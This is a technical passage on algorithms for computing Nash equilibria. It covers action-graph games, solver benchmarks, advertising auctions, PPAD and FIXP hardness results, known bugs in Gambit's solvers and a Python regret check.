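The global Newton method computes a Jacobian at every step, and simplicial subdivision uses expected payoffs to label the corners of its grid. Jiang and colleagues took GameTracer's program for the global Newton method and Gambit's for simplicial subdivision, and replaced only the routines that calculate the Jacobians and expected payoffs. From the same starting point, each new program follows the same path as the original and returns the same equilibrium.

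The encoding makes each step faster but does not reduce the number of steps, which can still grow exponentially. Iterated polymatrix approximation and Turocy's logit method also rely on expected payoffs or the Jacobian, so they can use the same faster routines.

### Symmetric equilibria

When all rivals use the same mixed strategy, the program does not need to add them one at a time. It can calculate the first probability directly and get each of the others from the one before. Suppose three rivals each choose site 4 with probability 1/3. The chance of no arrivals is (2/3)³ = 8/27. To go from k arrivals to k + 1, the program multiplies by

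(1/3)/(2/3) × (3 − k)/(k + 1),

which gives 12/27, 6/27 and 1/27. With several neighbouring sites, it moves one rival at a time from one site to another, in an order that visits every list of counts once. For an action with I neighbours, this is faster than the general method by a factor of about nI.

A version of the global Newton method searches only for the equilibria of a symmetric game in which all players use the same mixed strategy, so it tracks one strategy instead of one per player. For the ten-site game, its Jacobian has 100 entries, with at most 38 distinct values.

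The same idea also works for games with a few groups of identical players, such as the three kinds of beach vendor. These games always have an equilibrium in which all members of a group use the same strategy, and the program can calculate each group's counts separately before combining them.

An action-graph game may have no pure equilibrium, and deciding whether it has one is NP-complete in general. In 2007, Jiang and Leyton-Brown gave a polynomial-time algorithm for symmetric games in which no action has many neighbours and the action graph is close to a tree, as when the actions are sites in a row.

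### Correlated equilibria

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator picks a strategy profile at random and privately tells each player their own strategy, and no player can gain by disobeying alone. For example, if two players earn 1 each for matching and 0 otherwise, the mediator can toss a coin and tell both to play A or both to play B. If the players randomised independently instead, they would sometimes fail to match.

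A linear program can find a correlated equilibrium, but it has one variable per strategy profile, so the ten-site game would need 10¹⁰. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm avoids listing the profiles and needs only a fast way to compute expected payoffs, which action graphs provide. The equilibrium it returns is also compact, because it is a lottery over a limited number of mixed-strategy profiles, in each of which the players randomise independently.

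In 2010, Noah Stein and colleagues showed that the algorithm could fail to find an exact correlated equilibrium. They modified it to find an approximate one, in which no player can gain more than ε by disobeying. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in log(1/ε), so a very small ε is still practical. Jiang then presented a version that finds an exact correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding Nash equilibria, even in two-player games.

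### The 2011 experiments

Jiang and colleagues ran their tests on a cluster of 55 machines, each with two 3.2 GHz Intel Xeon processors and 2 GB of memory. They used three families of games:

- Coffee Shop games, usually with random payoffs
- job market games, in which 13 actions represent levels and fields of education
- symmetric games on random graphs, with random payoffs.

In the job market game, a PhD is worth 10 and costs 5, so someone who chooses it gets 10 − 5 = 5 if nobody else makes the same or a similar choice. If two people choose the same PhD, each gets 10/2 − 5 = 0.

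The first test measured the time to compute one expected payoff, averaged over 1,000 random strategy profiles. GameTracer, which reads the full payoff table, was faster on very small games. On a 5×5 Coffee Shop grid, GameTracer ran out of memory with more than five players, while the action-graph program took about a second with 80. On job market games, GameTracer could handle at most six players, while the action-graph program took about a quarter of a second with 24.

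When players used only about 40% of their actions, GameTracer took about 60% of its usual time and the action-graph program about 20%.

The next table shows results for complete equilibrium searches. The normal-form comparison is GameTracer for global Newton and Gambit for simplicial subdivision.

| Solver | Game | Players | Actions | Action graph | Normal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Newton | Coffee Shop | 12 | 17 | within a day for most starting points | out of memory above 5 players |
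| Global Newton | Coffee Shop | 4 | 49 | within an hour | slower |
| Global Newton | Job market | 6 | 13 | about 100 times faster | finished |
| Global Newton | Job market | 16 | 13 | 24 minutes on average | out of memory above 6 players |
| Simplicial subdivision | Coffee Shop | 4 | 17 | about 30 times faster | finished |
| Simplicial subdivision | Random graph | 8 | 5 | within a day for most games | out of memory above 5 players |
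| Simplicial subdivision | Random graph | 4 | 16 | about 3 minutes | about 2 hours |

The size of the payoff table does not explain every memory failure. A table for six players with five actions each holds only 93,750 payoffs and takes up less than a megabyte, so the failure on random graphs must have had another cause, such as the way the program stored its data.

The largest game solved was a job market game with 20 players, each with 13 actions. The global Newton method took 860 seconds to find an equilibrium, in which some players used mixed strategies.

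The number of players predicts search time poorly. The 20-player search took less time than the average for 16 players, probably because the running time depends heavily on the starting point. The program also solved a 16-player Coffee Shop game in 77 seconds, although some searches with 12 players took more than a day. The 16-player game used a regular payoff formula instead of random payoffs, and the equilibrium found was pure.

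The comparison between encodings is more reliable, because both versions of each solver followed the same path on the same game. However, the tests used only games that an action graph can describe compactly, and they did not include solvers for other compact encodings. The absolute times are also out of date, since the test machines had less memory than most phones have now.

### Advertising auctions

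The main economic application has been to auctions for the advertisements beside search results. Advertisers bid for a click, and higher-ranked bidders get better positions on the page. Search engines have used three main designs:

- In the generalised first-price auction, advertisers pay what they bid.
- In the unweighted second-price auction, they pay the next bid below theirs.
- In the weighted second-price auction, the search engine multiplies each bid by a measure of how likely users are to click on the advertisement. It ranks advertisers by the result, and each pays the lowest bid that would keep their position.

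Suppose three advertisers bid 10, 7 and 4 cents for two positions. In the first-price auction, the winners pay 10 and 7 cents, and in the unweighted second-price auction they pay 7 and 4. In the weighted auction, if the click probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the scores are 1.0, 1.4 and 0.8. The advertiser who bid 7 cents comes first and pays 5 cents, and the one who bid 10 comes second and pays 8.

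These auctions suit action graphs because advertisers don't need to know every rival's bid to work out their own result. Apart from ties, an advertiser's position in an unweighted auction depends on the number of higher bids, which a function node can count. The second-price payment is the highest bid below the advertiser's own, which another function node can compute.

In *Computational Analysis of Perfect-Information Position Auctions* (2014), Thompson and Leyton-Brown extended work they had begun in 2009. They drew advertisers' valuations at random, encoded each auction as an action-graph game, computed its equilibria and compared the results across three auction designs. They could often find an exact equilibrium in less than a second on a desktop PC.

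Across seven models of what advertisers value, the weighted auction consistently showed the best advertisements, measured by total value to advertisers and expected number of clicks. It almost always did well on average, even in models where theorists had shown that it could perform badly in the worst case. Revenue was less consistent, and for some distributions of valuations the weighted auction sometimes raised far more than the unweighted one and sometimes far less.

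These results are statistical, so they depend on the distributions that Thompson and Leyton-Brown chose. The method also assumes that advertisers know each other's valuations, which Thompson and Leyton-Brown justify on the grounds that advertisers bid against each other repeatedly and can see the effects. Bids must come from a finite list, which is fairly realistic because real advertisers have to bid in whole cents.

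### Later solvers and current software

In the same year as the experiments, Thompson, Leung and Leyton-Brown adapted support search to action graphs in *Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games via Support Enumeration* (2011). In their tests, the new solver was faster than the original support search and earlier solvers designed for action graphs, so the 2011 times for global Newton and simplicial subdivision were soon no longer the best available.

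Later work also tried to make the encoding easier. *The Positronic Economist* (Thompson, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2017) describes writing an action graph by hand as a job for experts. It presents a system that lets a user describe an auction or other mechanism in a Python-based language and then looks for the game's structure automatically.

The solver that Jiang and Leyton-Brown distribute as a separate C++ program offers global Newton and simplicial subdivision. It has changed little since 2013:

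| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2010 | Bayesian games |
| 3.0 | November 2011 | Symmetric equilibria |
| 3.1 | May 2013 | Bug fixes |

AGGUI, the accompanying Java editor, displays an equilibrium as a density map of the action graph. The density at each node is the expected number of players who choose it, which is the sum of the players' probabilities of choosing it. In a Coffee Shop game, the map shows where shops are likely to open.

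Gambit, the maintained alternative, includes action-graph code that Bhat, Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Thompson contributed. The developers' fixes to this code in July and August 2026 did not concern speed. The 2011 timings are for the separate solver, so they do not show how quickly Gambit 17 would solve the same games.

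## What limits the size of game that software can solve

A program using an action graph solved a 20-player game whose full payoff table no computer could store. This avoided the memory limit for one kind of game, but a solver can also run out of time or return a wrong answer. In tests by Černý and colleagues, two of the four solvers failed to finish most of the games within an hour, even though the largest payoff tables took up only about 2 megabytes, at eight bytes a payoff, on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory.

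### How large a table fits in memory

Sixteen gigabytes, a common size for a laptop, hold 2 billion payoffs at eight bytes each. A table for n players with s strategies each needs n · sⁿ payoffs, which gives these limits:

| Players | Most strategies each, as decimals | Size of that table | Most strategies each, as exact fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31,622 | 16.0 GB | 12,909 |
| 3 | 873 | 16.0 GB | 480 |
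| 5 | 52 | 15.2 GB | 36 |
| 10 | 6 | 4.8 GB | 5 |

The last column assumes 48 bytes per fraction. The numerator and the denominator each take 8 bytes for the number itself and 16 to record its length and location. Solvers also need working memory, so their actual limits are lower.

Adding memory helps little when a game has many players. If each player has two strategies, doubling memory from 16 to 32 gigabytes raises the maximum number of players from 26 to 27. A compact encoding helps much more. In the game with ten sites in a row, 16 gigabytes can hold the full payoff table for only 8 players, but can hold the action-graph payoffs for 1,143.

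Exact solvers also need memory for numbers that grow during the calculation. When the Lemke–Howson method pivots with integers, every number it stores is a determinant of part of a payoff matrix. A determinant of order k with entries up to M can be as large as (M√k)ᵏ. For a 1,000×1,000 game with payoffs up to 100, this limit is 10³⁵⁰⁰, which takes about 1.5 kilobytes to store. A million such numbers would fill 1.5 gigabytes, although the game's payoffs need only 16 megabytes. When only ten strategies are in the mix, the limit is about 25 digits.

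Some approximate methods avoid storing the table by sampling payoffs as needed. Černý and colleagues say that ADIDAS, the gradient-based method in OpenSpiel, can handle games with billions of outcomes.

### Finding the other end of a path

Suppose a directed graph has 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, each with at most one edge leading in and one leading out, so it consists of separate paths and loops. A short program computes the edges at any node, and one node is known to be the start of a path. The task is to find another node where a path starts or ends.

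The path must have another end, by the same argument that shows a Lemke–Howson path must end. Following the path therefore always reaches it, but this could take nearly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

PPAD is the class of search problems that a program can quickly translate into the problem of finding another end of a path in a graph, given a known start. Papadimitriou introduced the class in 1991, with the Lemke–Howson method as a motivation, according to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007). In that method, the nodes are pairs of polytope vertices, the known start is the artificial equilibrium and, in a game without ties, the other ends are the game's equilibria.

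The Lemke–Howson method can be slow because its paths are exponentially long in some games. Those games do not rule out a different method that finds an end of a path without following it.

### The hardness proofs of 2005 and 2006

A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Here "fast" means in polynomial time. Three groups of researchers showed in quick succession that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete:

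- Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved it for four or more players.
- Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, and independently Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, proved it for three.
- Chen and Deng then proved it for two.

With three or more players, the results concern ε-Nash equilibria with an exponentially small ε, because the probabilities in an exact equilibrium may be irrational. The two-player result was harder to predict because two-player games with rational payoffs always have rational equilibria, which Chen and colleagues describe as a reason for optimism about a fast algorithm.

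The proofs use games whose equilibria carry out a computation. Suppose player B earns 1 for choosing differently from player A, and A's payoffs do not depend on B. If A always plays 1, B plays 0, and if A always plays 0, B plays 1, so B's choice is the logical NOT of A's. Similar small games perform other operations. They can be combined into a large game that simulates, gate by gate, the program that describes the edges of a PPAD graph, so that any equilibrium reveals the end of a path. The four-player proof first builds a graphical game with many players, then has each of four players choose on behalf of many of them.

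PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness, the usual standard for hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains why NP-completeness does not apply to finding a Nash equilibrium. NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

### Does accepting some regret help?

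Chen and colleagues also proved that finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game stays PPAD-complete when ε is 1/n^c for any constant c > 0, where n is the number of strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. No program can therefore solve every such game in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

For a fixed ε, such as 0.1, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a faster method in 2003. It relies on the fact that some ε-Nash equilibrium uses simple probabilities, which come from a small sample of strategies, so a program can try all such samples. The running time is

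n^(O(log n / ε²)),

which lies between polynomial and exponential. In practice the method is hopeless. For 100 strategies and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives more than 10⁹⁰⁰ steps even if the constant hidden by the O is 1.

A much faster method for small fixed ε is unlikely. In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016), Aviad Rubinstein proved that, for some fixed ε, this running time is close to the best possible, assuming that the path-end problem needs nearly exponential time ("ETH for PPAD").

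### Exact equilibria with three or more players

A profile with low regret can be far from every exact equilibrium, so some users may instead want a guarantee that the profile is close to one. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) places the problem of finding an exact equilibrium in games with three or more players in the class FIXP. Problems in this class ask for a point x with x = F(x), where a short sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions, maxima and minima computes F. The three-player problem is complete for FIXP.

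With three or more players, equilibrium probabilities can be extremely small because a game can force one probability to equal the square of another. Squaring 1/2 ten times in a row gives 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is too small for ordinary floating-point numbers to hold at full precision. Another player's choice may depend on whether that probability is exactly zero.

A program can still try to compute decimals within a chosen distance of an exact equilibrium. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) notes that this task is complete for FIXPₐ, the approximate version of FIXP. Goldberg's *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) connects the task to comparing sums of square roots. A fast way to get close to exact equilibria would also make these comparisons fast. For example, √10 + √11 and √5 + √18 are both about 6.479 and differ only in the fourth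 decimal place. With longer sums, a program may need far more digits to tell which is larger.

### Choosing among equilibria

Finding an equilibrium with a particular property can be harder than finding any equilibrium at all. In 2003, Conitzer and Sandholm showed how to turn any logical formula into a two-player game that always has an equilibrium in which both players choose a default strategy. The game has another equilibrium, with higher payoffs, for each way of making the formula true.

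A Boolean formula can be encoded as a game that always has one easily found equilibrium and has a better one only if the formula can be true. Deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete, so it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium, or one whose total payoff exceeds a given amount. A mixed-integer solver can search for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, but no such solver can be fast on every game unless P = NP.

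A sign called the index distinguishes the two ends of a Lemke–Howson path. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, September 2026) shows that in two-player games without ties, equilibria with index −1 correspond to starts of paths and those with index +1 to finishes. An ordinary PPAD problem accepts either kind of end, while PPADS accepts only a finish. Any method that solves the PPADS problem therefore solves the PPAD problem too, but nobody has shown the reverse.

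Economists care whether an equilibrium has index +1 because, under many models of learning, an isolated equilibrium can be stable only if it does. In the 3×2 game, this rules out stability for the equilibrium where player 1 mixes rows 1 and 2. Lemke–Howson, started from the artificial equilibrium, and the logit method both lead to equilibria with index +1 in games without ties. A future method that quickly found an arbitrary equilibrium might lead to one with a different index.

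Even checking a two-player game for the ties that make it degenerate is NP-complete, according to a 2013 proof by Ye Du that Kontogiannis and colleagues cite.

### Why compact encodings stay in PPAD

The ten-site game's full table has 10¹¹ payoffs, but finding an ε-Nash equilibrium from its short action-graph file is still a PPAD problem. Simplicial subdivision shows why, because it computes expected payoffs at each grid point to choose a label, and the labels determine the next step. If the encoding gives expected payoffs in polynomial time, every step is quick and a short program describes the whole graph of steps. Even a single step may take too long when expected payoffs are hard to compute, as in circuit games.

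A two-player table is a special case of an action graph, so the action-graph problem is also at least as hard and therefore PPAD-complete.

Other kinds of structure lower the difficulty. Yannakakis explains that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is complete for PLS, a class of problems that local improvement can solve. Drivers who keep switching to faster routes may need exponentially many switches to reach a pure equilibrium. Finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, is in both PLS and PPAD. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) proves that this problem is complete for CLS, the class of problems in both, even when the delay on each road is a linear function of traffic.

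### Action-graph games with fast approximation

Daskalakis, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2008), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games*, give a polynomial-time method for finding an ε-Nash equilibrium under three conditions:

- No action has many neighbours.
- The action graph is close to a tree, as measured by treewidth.
- The players belong to a few types, and all players of a type have the same actions.

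The third condition guarantees an equilibrium in which all players of a type use the same mixed strategy. With one type and a tree, the method works as follows:

1. Allow only probabilities that are multiples of δ = ε/(2dn), where d is the largest number of neighbours and n the number of players.
2. Guess the payoff that all the actions in use should earn.
3. Work from the tips of the tree to its root, and record at each action which probabilities are compatible with a near-equilibrium further out.
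4. Choose an entry at the root where the probabilities add up to 1, and go back through the tables to read off the strategy.

The ten-site game meets all three conditions. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.1, δ is 1/600. The table for an inner site then has about 601³ × 21, or 4.6 billion, entries. Halving ε makes the table about 16 times larger. The method runs in polynomial time, but the path-following solvers are a more realistic choice for this game.

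Dropping a condition can make the problem hard. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete on trees with an unlimited number of types, and on graphs of unlimited treewidth with a single type. In both cases, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. A square grid of m sites has a treewidth of √m, so large grids don't meet the conditions for the fast method.

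### What the proofs of 2026 changed

Many lower bounds in computer science relied on the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which states that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, needs time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI proved the hypothesis false and supplied a computer-checked proof. The new algorithm, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, solves formulas with n variables in time roughly

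2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the saving reduces the exponent for a million variables by only about 3%. Rubinstein's assumption about PPAD ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent, so it allows for savings of this kind. The refutation weakens the case for the assumption but doesn't contradict it. The original hypothesis no longer supports the bounds that rest on it, including any for graphical games.

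Approximating an equilibrium may remain hard even if a small fraction of the players may have a large regret. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) proves that, if the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture is true, this problem is PPAD-complete for some fixed regret and some fixed fraction of players, even in polymatrix games with two actions and three neighbours per player.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". "Quasilinear" means that translating one problem into another makes it only slightly longer, so lower bounds on running time carry over almost unchanged. According to *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), the quasilinear version is the original, stronger form of the conjecture.

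*FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (November 2026) still classifies finding a two-player equilibrium as PPAD-complete and finding an exact three-player equilibrium as FIXP-complete. None of these results rules out fast algorithms for PPAD problems, which would certainly exist if P equalled NP. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) judged that none of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October, including the one on PPAD, brought that question closer to an answer.

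### What worst-case results leave open

A PPAD-completeness proof concerns the hardest games of each size. It does not give the number of strategies at which a solver becomes slow or show that auctions or card games are among the hard cases. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta that random two-player games can be solved in polynomial time on average.

For two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, the best polynomial-time method in 2015 guaranteed a regret (ε) of at most about 0.34, and Argyrios Deligkas and colleagues lowered that bound to about 1/3 in 2022. A regret that large would be useless to most economists, but in practice solvers without such guarantees routinely reach regrets below one millionth.

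Small random changes to the payoffs do not make hard games easy, however. If random noise of at most σ is added to every payoff, each expected payoff changes by at most σ, and each regret by at most 2σ. An exact equilibrium of the noisy game is therefore a 2σ-Nash equilibrium of the original. Since finding a 1/n-Nash equilibrium is already hard, a program that quickly solved noisy versions of every game could be used, with the help of randomness, to solve every PPAD problem quickly.

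### Wrong answers from Gambit's solvers

A solver that fits in memory and finishes in time can still be wrong. The Gambit Project lists these faults among its corrections:

| Corrected in | Solver | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 16.1.1, January 2024 | lp | returned profiles that were not equilibria on trees with chance moves after the first node |
| 16.2.0, April 2024 | ipa | could return a profile that was not an equilibrium |
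| 16.2.0, April 2024 | enumpoly | could run forever or miss equilibria because of rounding |
| 16.5.0, January 2026 | sequence-form solvers | gave wrong output on trees with payoffs before the end |
| 16.7.0, July 2026 | simpdiv | could fail because of a faulty check when swapping rows |
| 17.0.0-alpha.1, August 2026 | lcp | hid internal errors instead of reporting them |

Exact arithmetic prevents only some of these faults. The lp and lcp solvers can work entirely in fractions, which avoids rounding errors, but they still give wrong answers if the equations are wrong. The Gambit Project describes the enumpoly fault as fixed "on known cases", so similar faults may remain.

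### What a regret check can catch

Suppose a faulty solver returns (4/5, 1/5, 0) and (1/3, 2/3) for the 3×2 game. Each strategy belongs to an equilibrium, but not to the same one. This Python program calculates both players' regrets from the original payoffs:

```
from fractions import Fraction as F

A = [[3, 3], [2, 5], [0, 6]]
B = [[3, 2], [2, 6], [3, 1]]

def regrets(x, y):
    rows = [sum(a * q for a, q in zip(r, y)) for r in A]
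    cols = [sum(p * r[j] for p, r in zip(x, B))
            for j in range(len(y))]
    return (max(rows) - sum(p * v for p, v in zip(x, rows)),
            max(cols) - sum(q * v for q, v in zip(y, cols)))

print(*regrets([F(4, 5), F(1, 5), 0], [F(1, 3), F(2, 3)]))
```

It prints `4/5 0`. Player 1 would get 4 from either row 2 or row 3 but gets only 16/5 by mixing rows 1 and 2, so the profile is not an equilibrium. A complete check would also confirm that each player's probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1.

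Gambit's `max_regret()` performs the same calculation on the game that Gambit has loaded, so it cannot detect payoffs entered in the wrong order. The checking functions have also had faults. Until October 2023, Gambit's regrets for game trees did not follow the standard definition, and version 16.4.1 corrected payoff calculations for some profiles converted from trees to tables. Calculating separately from the original payoffs avoids both problems.

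Checking a proposed equilibrium takes little computation compared with finding one. For the largest tables that fit in 16 gigabytes, the program reads each of about 2 billion payoffs once. But rounding limits how small a regret the check can confirm. When a program adds a billion positive terms one at a time in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the relative error can reach about 10⁻⁷.

Checking regret cannot reveal a missing equilibrium, because every profile on an incomplete list may have zero regret. A two-player game without ties has an odd number of equilibria, so a solver that lists only two equilibria of the 3×2 game has missed at least one. Counting is only a partial test, because a list with only row 1 against column 1 passes it even though two equilibria are missing. That list also passes a test of whether the indices add up to +1, because the indices of the two missing equilibria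 have opposite signs and cancel.

Running a second solver may reveal an equilibrium that the first one missed. Only a complete method, such as enummixed for two-player games, can establish that the list of equilibria is complete, and only if the program has no bugs.

### What is feasible

Tests or calculations support these sizes. Larger games may also be solvable, except where an entry is a memory limit, and some smaller games may be too hard for every solver.

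| Players | Structure | Goal | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | constant-sum | one, exact | thousands of strategies each | one variable per strategy; standard linear-programming solvers handle thousands |
| 2 | zero-sum game tree | one, exact | thousands of sequences | about one variable per sequence and information set |
| 2 | none | one | 300 strategies each, or 1,000 in random games | tests by Porter and colleagues |
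| 2 | none | all | 15 strategies each | limit of the online solver by Avis and colleagues; at most 341,088 vertices per polytope |
| 2 | two rank-2 payoff matrices | all | 500 strategies each | tests by Feinstein and colleagues |
| 3 | none | all | 2 strategies each | 27 combinations of supports, worked by hand; 5 strategies each give 29,791 |
| 3 | game tree | approximate | 601 nodes | Ganzfried's test of Gambit's logit solver |
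| up to 6 | random graphical games, stored as full tables | one, to numerical precision | up to 6 strategies each | 96 games solved within an hour by Černý and colleagues |
| 10 | none | any that needs the full table | at most 6 strategies each | memory limit for 16 GB |
| 20 | action graph for the job market | one, approximate | 13 actions each | 860-second run by Jiang and colleagues |
| 10 | ten sites in a row | approximate, with guaranteed polynomial time | 4.6 billion table entries per inner site at ε = 0.1 | calculation from the method of Daskalakis and colleagues |
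| 1,143 | ten sites in a row | storage only | 10 actions each | memory limit for 16 GB |
| many | payoffs sampled as needed | approximate, without a guarantee | billions of outcomes | ADIDAS, as described by Černý and colleagues |
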